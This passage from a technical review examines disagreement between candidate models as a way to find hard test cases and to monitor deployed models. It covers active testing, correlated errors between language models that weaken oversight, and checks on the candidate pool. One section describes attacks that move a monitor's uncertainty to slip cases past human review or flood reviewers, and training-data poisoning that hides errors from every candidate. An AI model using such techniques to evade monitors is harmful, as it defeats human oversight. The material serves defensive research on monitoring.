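Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, chose tests by outcome instead of by action. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using rewards. They trained more than 100 policies for each of four small video games and used up to 20 of them to select starting states. A policy failed a test if its game ended within ten steps.

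A state's difficulty score is the share of selecting policies that fail from it, unless all of them fail, in which case the score is zero. The highest scores therefore go to states where nearly every policy fails but at least one survives. This removes tests that no policy could pass, which are common when a search looks only for failures. In Space Invaders, as few as 38% of the failures found for a single policy were from states that at least one of the other policies survived. The rest may have been impossible to survive, though an untested policy might have survived some of them.

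Betten and colleagues then gave the tests to 20 policies that had not been used to select them. These policies failed 5 to 23 percentage points more often on tests chosen with 15 policies than on tests chosen with one, depending on the game and on how the candidate tests were generated. Each extra selecting policy added the same amount of computation but increased the tests' difficulty by less and less.

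They also spread the tests over a grid, keeping only the hardest state in each cell. One axis measures how much the policies' experiences differ from that state, and the other measures how confident the policies are at the start. In Space Invaders, the grid's tests led to about 31 different observations each, compared with 2.3 for the 2,500 hardest tests chosen without a grid. In Breakout, the grid gave slightly less variety. In Asterix, a single new policy accounted for 91% of all passes on the tests chosen without a grid, so those tests hardly distinguished between the other policies.

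These policies all learned the same game with the same algorithm, so they resemble a deep ensemble more than a set of models of a demonstrator. The experiment supports using several policies to find states that are hard for policies in general, but it doesn't show that those states expose faults specific to one new policy.

A tester can build this kind of selection into existing software. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that can change or check a simulated environment before and after each of the policy's actions. Users supply their own testing method, which could be a disagreement score. The tool does not yet run tests in parallel, and its developers have not studied it with separate simulators such as CARLA, which is common in research on self-driving cars.

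Two demonstrations show why disagreement shouldn't be the only way to choose test inputs. The first tested a policy for landing a spacecraft by varying the initial push on it. Two guided searches found particular clusters of failures, while random tests showed that the policy was especially unsafe when the push was downwards and to the right. The second used *metamorphic testing*, which doesn't need a reference policy or a known correct answer. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, it found more than 100 cases where the policy succeeded from a difficult start but failed from an easier one with the pole closer to upright.

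### Imitators that ask for help

Some learning systems choose probes while they act. They copy a demonstrator and hand over control when models of the demonstrator disagree.

Several methods build on DAgger, a training method in which an expert supplies the correct action for states the learner has reached. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) train a group of networks and let the learner act only when the networks' actions have low variance and their average is close to the expert's action. On a pendulum-balancing task, the variance condition let the learner act mainly near states it had seen before. The closeness condition alone also let it act in scattered states where it matched the expert by chance, so one matching action is weak evidence that a policy can handle a situation.

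*DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) uses dropout to estimate variance and queries the expert only in states where it is high. In a car-racing game and a simulated running task, the learner performed about as well as one trained with DAgger while making fewer queries, and better than one that queried at random. This is direct evidence that disputed states make useful training examples, but a useful training example need not be a state in which the policy fails.

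Cohen and colleagues' imitator is more cautious. It keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and considers every model whose weight is not negligible compared with the weights of the models ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If one model gives "left" 80% and "right" 20%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the imitator goes left 60% of the time, goes right 20% and asks for help 20%. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability is also limited with the imitator in charge, and that requests for help become rare.

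In a toy example, the imitator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. It needed help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, which was about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left in any of 20 runs. But the demonstrator was one of about half a million models that the imitator could examine individually, and the imitator took into account models with relative weights as low as 10⁻¹⁴. A few thousand random draws from a neural network's posterior would almost certainly miss a model that rare.

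Models can also agree in situations where a mistake would be dangerous. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) compares the variance within a group of driving policies with a human supervisor's decisions in a simulator. When the car ahead suddenly turned right, the human thought it necessary to step in, but the variance stayed below the threshold for requesting help. On a curve that the policy could already handle, the variance was high enough to request help that the human thought unnecessary. These two moments were selected, so they are little evidence of how often such mismatches occur. Cai and colleagues also trained a system to predict when a human would intervene, and report a 40% improvement over Thrifty-DAgger, a variance-based method, in both human effort and learning efficiency. These results suggest that a stress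 test should include situations where an error would be serious, even if the models agree about them.

Robotics papers still use EnsembleDAgger as a baseline, for instance *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026). The method assumes that the expert mostly acts one way in each state. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the networks may disagree strongly where either choice is safe, or they may average the two and head straight for the obstacle.

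### Language models

There is little direct evidence for language models. In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave more than 300,000 requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each request required a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. Zhang and colleagues then calculated the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each value, and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement on that request.

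They then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. Three models judged whether each answer complied, by majority vote.

| Requests, 1,000 from each group | At least one of five models flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

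Choosing requests by disagreement produced more flagged answers. Part of the increase in the middle column is expected, because more varied answers give the judges more chances to object to one. The right-hand column is stronger evidence, because variety should make it easier for at least one answer to comply. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these cases to faults in the rules, which sometimes contradict one another. The judges were also unreliable, since any two agreed on only about 70% of answers.

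The 12 models are finished products from companies with different aims and training data, so some of their disagreement reflects deliberate choices. They are not a set of models that could all plausibly have come from the same training data. Each request also calls for a single answer, while many language models now work as agents that take long series of actions. The study therefore supports using disagreement to find difficult requests, but it does not test the full procedure on a policy whose actions change the situations it later faces.

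### Estimating the failure rate from chosen tests

A list of probes is meant to contain an unusual number of failures, so the failure rate on it says little about the policy as a whole. Suppose a tester has 1,000 states that represent normal use. The candidates dispute 50 of them, and the policy fails in 40% of those and in 1% of the other 950. Testing 20 disputed states reveals about 8 failures, while testing 20 random states reveals about 0.6. But the policy's true failure rate is

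0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.95%,

and a report that it fails 40% of the time would be wrong by a factor of more than 13.

The tester can correct this by sampling from both groups and weighting each group's failure rate by its share of all states. A tester who samples 20 disputed states and 80 others finds 8.8 failures on average. The raw rate of 8.8% is about three times too high, but the weighted calculation above gives 2.95% on average. The table compares three ways to allocate 100 tests, and its last column gives the standard deviation of the estimated failure rate.

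| Tests | Average number of failures found | Uncertainty of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random states | 3 | 1.6 points |
| 20 disputed, 80 others | 8.8 | 1.1 points |
| 50 disputed, 50 others | 20.5 | 1.3 points |

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the undisputed states, because there are so many of them. More than 40% of samples of 80 undisputed states contain no failures, and the estimate then drops to about 2%. A tester who mainly wants to repair the policy should test all 50 disputed states, which still gives a better estimate than random testing. If the main goal is to measure the failure rate, about four-fifths of the tests should go to undisputed states.

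*Active testing* extends this approach from two groups to a separate selection probability for every input. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses a second model, the *surrogate*, to predict the correct labels. To estimate a classifier's error rate, the method picks each input with probability proportional to the surrogate's probability that the classifier is wrong on it. If the surrogate is a set of candidate models that each output one label, that probability is the share of them that disagree with the classifier.

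To remove the bias, the method multiplies the loss on the m-th chosen input by

v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where N is the number of inputs available, M is the number of labels the tester can afford, and q is the probability of choosing that input at that step. The average of these weighted losses is correct on average, however poor the surrogate is, provided that every remaining input has some chance of selection. With only one test, the weight is simply 1/(Nq), so an input that the tester was twice as likely to pick counts half as much. Errors shared by all the candidates would drop out of the estimate if undisputed inputs had no chance of selection, so the tester should give every input a small minimum probability.

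Sampling in proportion to the expected loss, which Kossen and colleagues describe as the best achievable rule, is optimal for pass-or-fail tests only if the surrogate predicts exactly which tests the policy will fail. In the example, this rule picks each disputed state 40 times as often as any other, so a failure has a weight of 0.07 in a disputed state and 2.95 elsewhere. The rare, heavily weighted failures outside the disputed states make one weighted test exactly as noisy as one random test. Sampling in proportion to the *square root* of the expected failure rate picks each disputed state about six times as often as any other and almost halves the variance, so the tester needs roughly half as many tests for the same precision.

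*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applied active testing to text classification, using a loss that varies continuously with the model's confidence. The surrogate was a language model given a few labelled examples in its prompt, with no further training. Compared with random sampling, active testing typically reduced the error of the estimated loss by 25% to 50%. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model with 70 billion. On multiple-choice questions, which were harder, the method still helped in most cases, but not when the surrogate was too weak for the task.

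It also failed on a set of film-review sentences when the surrogate and the model under test were the same 70-billion-parameter model with examples in its prompt. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 sentences with the highest loss were mislabelled. The surrogate probably gave these sentences a low chance of selection because it agreed with the model, so any that were selected had a large weight as well as a large loss. Removing the sentences with the highest losses solved the problem. A tester who finds a failure among inputs on which the surrogate and the model agree should therefore check the label before counting it, since one wrong label there can distort the whole estimate.

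## Checking whether the candidate pool misleads the test

If no candidate disagrees with the base model, the tester gets no alarm and no list of disputed inputs, and has little reason to pay for labels. The lack of disagreement is reassuring only if some candidate would have been right where the base model was wrong. A pool of very similar models may contain no such candidate. A pool that includes poor models can raise false alarms, because their disagreements are weak evidence that the base model is wrong.

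### Candidates that make the same mistakes

Candidates trained on the same data can all learn the same wrong rule for inputs that the data cover poorly. A shared feature extractor makes this more likely, which is why D3M's last-layer draws barely differ. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes the same problem in a group of last layers trained on one frozen network. The layers start from different random weights but tend to learn similar rules because they share the same features, labels and loss. Such a group can still give uncertain predictions on corrupted versions of familiar inputs, but according to *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026), it should be weak at detecting inputs that the shared features cannot represent.

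Training whole networks separately does not always help. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained graph neural networks, which make predictions from the links between items, had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Under covariate shift their errors grew, yet combining them improved the log-likelihood by less than 3%.

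Different architectures can share errors too. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) trained ten kinds of classifier to label the pixels of an image recorded at many wavelengths. In one of five training runs, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, nearly all of them from two classes that were hard to tell apart by wavelength. All ten misclassified 1,156 of those pixels in all five runs.

The largest measurements of shared errors come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. For 71 models and 14,042 questions from the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. For 349 models and 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. One might expect candidates trained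 on a single data set to be less independent than these models, which different companies trained.

On the second leaderboard, sharing a company or a base architecture raised the figure by about 7 or 8 percentage points. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend using a different measure of similarity. The supplier's name is a poor guide to independence. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues found no public statement linking them.

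Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed such correlations as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They judged 1,000 sentence pairs that 100 people had already labelled. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

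independent models. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers were wrong. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a similar result for 17 models that answer questions about images, which were worth fewer than three independent voters.

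An alarm based on the maximum needs only one candidate that is right where the base model is wrong, but an average correlation may not show whether the pool contains one. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10 of 100 inputs, and each pair shares five errors. If all the pairs share the same five, no model exposes those errors, whereas if each pair shares a different five, every input has at least one model that gets it right. The error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

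*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures its effect on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. Some of these shared failures would still show up as disagreement, because models can give different wrong answers to such problems. If there were only two possible outputs, models that were all wrong would all give the same answer, so they would not disagree.

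### How many errors a second model exposes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of language models that judged the same true and false claims. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

They tested 15 models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters on five data sets. To get each verdict, they mostly used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. On average, the more accurate model in a pair made errors that the other model disagreed with only 39% to 43% of the time, depending on the type of probe. Both models made the remaining errors.

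Choosing models from different families did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. With one type of probe, the share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, although the average correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With the other type, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows that accuracy matters as well as variety. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both models. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15% reduces the share to 6.8%. A tester may therefore gain little by adding unusual but inaccurate candidates.

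### Finding and widening a narrow pool

The clearest sign of a narrow pool is a maximum disagreement rate that stays at its usual level on a batch that labels later show to contain many more errors. To check for this in advance, a tester can use labelled inputs to compare how often the selected candidate disagrees with the base model when the base model is wrong and when it is right. A candidate that disagrees with 40% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones is informative, but one that disagrees with 40% of both is not. Counting the errors that *any* candidate disagrees with would be useless for D3M, because at least one of the 5,000 random labels for an input will almost always differ from the base model's output.

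Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must both have accepted the false one. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their text answers, depending on the data set. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. It also can't be used on an ordinary hospital classifier, which gives each patient only one label and so cannot contradict itself in this way.

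A classifier trained to find shared errors from the models' activations had an area under the ROC curve of 0.82 on the data sets it had learned from, but only about 0.65 on new ones. It would therefore be least reliable on new data, where a monitor needs it.

Running the same model again does little to fix a misleading candidate pool, because the runs often make the same mistakes. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) showed six models images of tangled paths and asked for a sequence of eight colours, running each model three times. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time.

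Choosing models by how they behave is more promising. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts by compressing the answers in pairs. Two answers that compress much better together than apart have a similar structure. After allowing for length, character frequencies, meaning and ability, models with less similar answers shared fewer wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. The link was modest (average correlation −0.22). Under majority voting, groups of five models chosen by this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

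Other methods widen a pool built from one network. In *Perturb and Correct*, Quint (2026) randomly changes a hidden layer, then adjusts the next layer to keep the outputs on a set of calibration data nearly the same. The resulting models can still differ on other data, and they take much less compute and storage than a deep ensemble. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* instead trains the last layers to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Both methods are designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, so a tester would still have to check whether the extra disagreement correlates with errors.

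### Candidates that are simply bad models

A pool can also be too wide. The candidate that disagrees most with the base model may then be the least accurate, and its disagreements may reflect its own errors.

Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the labels that D3M selects could have come from well-performing models. In each of 1,000 calibration rounds, they sampled labels for a familiar batch and the whole training set together. They took the draw with the most disagreement on the batch and compared its training labels with the correct ones. The last column below is an estimate that is not in the D3M paper.

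| Data set | Selected draw, on training data | Base model, on validation data | Random label from a well-calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 65% | 76% | about 64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 55% | 70% | 50% to 58% |

A well-performing model should be at least as accurate on the training data as the base model is on validation data. Nguyen and colleagues therefore conclude that the selected draws most likely lie outside H_p.

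The last column suggests that the drop in accuracy is about what one would expect from picking labels at random according to the model's probabilities, even if the network's weights are reasonable. If a model gives its output a probability of 76% for every heart patient and is right 76% of the time, a label picked this way is right with probability 0.76² + 0.24², or about 64%. For CIFAR-10, this probability depends on how the remaining 30% is divided among the other nine classes.

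The experiment also does not show that the selected draw is worse than the others. If D3M samples each input's label separately, as its formulas describe, a draw's disagreements on the batch are independent of its labels for the training set. In that case, the 65% and 55% figures are the accuracy of an average draw.

Selection favours poor candidates when each draw is a complete model. In the threshold example, suppose the pool contains every threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, but only those from 0.4 to 0.6 fit the training data perfectly. On familiar data, the search picks a candidate near 0.3 or 0.7, because the least accurate models disagree most with the base model, whose threshold is 0.5.

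### When the bias cancels out

Nguyen and colleagues reply, as they do about their badly adjusted balance, that the poor fit affects calibration and monitoring equally. This is right for unshifted batches, where poor candidates do not by themselves raise the false positive rate.

On shifted data, the bias cancels only if the candidates' own faults add as much disagreement as they do on familiar data. Even then, the test becomes less sensitive. Suppose there are two classes, a good candidate disagrees with the base model on a share d of inputs, and random errors flip a share r of its labels. The disagreement rate becomes

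r + (1 − 2r)d.

If d is 5% on familiar data and 25% on new data, the difference is 20 percentage points. With r = 30%, the rates become 32% and 40%, so the difference shrinks to 8 points.

The bias does not cancel when a shift changes how often the poor candidates are wrong. The table shows this for a base model threshold of 0.5 and a true threshold of 0.6.

| Inputs | Base model's error | Highest disagreement, thresholds 0.4 to 0.6 | Highest disagreement, thresholds 0.3 to 0.7 |
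|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| All between 0.6 and 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% between 0.5 and 0.6, the rest between 0.9 and 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, the wide pool raises a false alarm because all the new inputs fall where the candidate at 0.7 is wrong. In the bottom row, it misses a real rise in errors because its disagreement on familiar data was already above 10%. The pool of well-performing thresholds gets both cases right.

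The balance argument also cannot explain how D3M detects harmful shifts. Without random labels, D3M can hardly distinguish deteriorated data from familiar data. Nearly all of the difference it finds must therefore come from random labels contradicting the base model more often on the new inputs, where the model is less confident. If random labels had the same effect on both kinds of data, D3M would have almost nothing to detect. But this also means D3M can raise a false alarm when the data shifts towards patients whose outcomes the model predicts correctly but with little confidence.

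The remedy is to remove poor candidates before calibration. A tester who draws whole sets of last-layer weights can score each set on labelled familiar data and keep only the sets within the error limit. This needs no training data after release. The remaining candidates may be too similar, so the tester has to check the pool for shared errors again.

Methods that train a candidate for each batch can check its accuracy during training. Detectron, for example, stops training when a candidate's accuracy on held-out data drops. Ginsberg and colleagues explain that if the batch is familiar, no general pattern separates it from the training data, so the candidate can learn to disagree only by memorising individual inputs. Memorising them tends to lower its accuracy on other familiar inputs, which shows up as a drop on the held-out data.

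### The wrong class of models

Removing inaccurate candidates does not help if the whole class of models is unsuitable. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane, where a quadratic curve separates the true classes. One group of new points lies close to the training data and another lies further away.

Candidates with only straight boundaries all agree on both groups. Quadratic candidates agree on the near group but can differ on the far one. Candidates with more complex boundaries can differ even on the near group. The candidate class therefore determines which shifts count as harmful.

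Ginsberg and colleagues accept that Detectron cannot handle a class that is too simple. A model from such a class can still do well on familiar data. In the earlier example where the correct labels turn negative above 1, no threshold model can represent the true rule, yet the base model at 0.5 makes no errors on the training distribution, which ends at 1. This is an exception to their argument that developers are unlikely to release such models because they often do badly even on familiar data.

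A slightly richer class, *interval models*, would include such rules. An interval model has two cut-offs and outputs "positive" between them. The upper cut-off can lie beyond all the data, so every threshold model is also an interval model. The table gives the maximum disagreement rate for candidates that make no training errors.

| Class of candidates | New inputs in [0.9, 1] | New inputs in [0.4, 0.6] | New inputs in [1, 1.2] |
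|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Intervals | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Any rule that fits the training examples | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On inputs between 1 and 1.2, the threshold pool gives no warning and the interval pool gives the strongest possible one. The base model is wrong on all of these inputs if the true rule is the interval, which would justify the warning, but right on all of them if the true rule is a plain threshold at 0.5. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so we cannot tell from the data which pool to trust.

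The bottom row is the extreme case of too much flexibility. Some rule can match every training example and contradict the base model on every other input, including unseen familiar ones. The calibration rates are therefore also 1, so no batch can stand out.

A low disagreement rate on inputs far from the training data is therefore a reason to doubt the model class. A tester can find such inputs by using a distance measure, such as the relative Mahalanobis distance, alongside disagreement. The tester can then build a second pool from a more flexible class with the same error limit. If only the second pool contains models that disagree with the trained model on these inputs, the verdict depends on an assumption about the true rule, and labels are the best way to settle it. In the example, a single negative label at 1.1 would rule out every threshold model that fits the training data.

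### Manipulated inputs and training data

The problems so far arise by accident, but someone may also try to mislead a monitor. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, describe two aims an attacker might have. Small changes to an input can lower a model's measured uncertainty, so that a doubtful case passes without human review. Other changes can raise it, so that reviewers have too many cases to handle. In a hospital, the second kind of attack could lead staff to ignore the monitor's warnings.

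Ledda and colleagues argue that *adversarial training*, in which a model learns from inputs altered to cause errors, also limits how far an attacker can move its uncertainty. They support this with theory and tests on public image classifiers. Most research on such attacks concerns the confidence of a single model, so the results are more relevant to D3M, whose random labels largely measure confidence, than to pools of separate models. Adversarial training also tends to make a model less confident, which could increase disagreement on familiar data and make D3M less sensitive.

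Tampering with the training data can make every candidate wrong on the same inputs. Suppose the true threshold is 0.4, and someone adds training examples between 0.4 and 0.55 with the wrong label, "negative". The thresholds that fit the data then run from 0.55 to 0.6. If the base model's threshold is 0.575 and new inputs are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, no candidate disagrees with the base model on more than 12.5% of inputs, but the base model is wrong on 87.5%. Drawing more candidates from the same pool would not reveal the error. Nguyen and colleagues leave deliberately mislabelled data to future work.

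A partial defence is to train some candidates without each data source in turn. A candidate that never saw the tampered source could still learn a threshold near 0.4 and would then disagree with the base model on most of the new inputs. But candidates with less training data are usually less accurate, so they need the same accuracy checks as the others. The calibration data also need protection, because anyone who can add unusual inputs to them can raise the alarm threshold.

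*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes a kind of evasion that no choice of candidates can prevent. Fraudsters can change their methods while keeping the recorded details of their transactions similar to those of legitimate ones, so the inputs look the same as before and only the correct labels change.

### Checks before and after release

The selected candidate's accuracy needs testing on labelled data that played no part in choosing the pool, because candidates can pass the screening by luck. Suppose the tester screens 5,000 candidates on 500 labelled cases, with an error limit of 10%. If every candidate has a true error rate of 12%, more than 400 will pass on average. A second set of labelled cases gives an unbiased estimate of the selected candidate's error rate. If alarms come mainly from candidates with error rates near or above the limit, the pool is too wide.

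To check the pool's diversity, the tester can build a small comparison pool with another architecture and, if possible, data from another source. A hospital, for example, might use records from a different hospital. The tester can then compare how many of the base model's known errors each pool exposes at the same level of accuracy. Counting architectures or suppliers is not a substitute for this comparison, as the ten image classifiers show.

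Adding artificial changes to labelled data tests the whole monitor. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* did this with about 590,000 card transactions. Its monitor detected every change in the inputs, including those that came with changed labels, but missed changes in the labels alone. Because the monitor combined several warning signs, the experiment does not show how well a disagreement test would do.

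Testing the candidate pool requires a planted change that includes inputs the models have not learned about. A hospital could remove all patients over 85 from the training data, retrain the base model and the candidates, and then add those patients to the test batches. Because their outcomes are known, the tester can measure how far the error rate rises. For comparison, the tester can create a harmless shift by changing the mix of patients whom the training data covers well. The tester should repeat this with many groups, because a monitor that catches 20 out of 20 harmful shifts could still have a true detection rate as low as 86% on shifts of that kind, at 95% confidence.

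After release, the tester needs labels from some batches that raised no alarm. The sample should be random, because a sample of disputed inputs would leave out the errors that every candidate shares. The hospital can check every such batch, because it learns the outcome two weeks after each mortality forecast. Where labels cost money, the tester needs a sample large enough to detect a rise in errors. If the base model's error rate has risen from 10% to 15% without an alarm, a standard test at the 5% level would detect this less than half the time with 100 labels, and about nine times in ten with 400.

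The tester can use the same labels to estimate how often the pool itself fails, by counting the inputs on which the base model was wrong and the selected candidate agreed with it. Chen uses a standard method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to put limits on the rate at which all models fail together, and the tester can apply it to these shared errors too. If 6 of 300 randomly chosen inputs are shared errors, the estimated rate is 2%, and the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 4%. A labelled audit can also detect a change in the correct labels that leaves the inputs unchanged.
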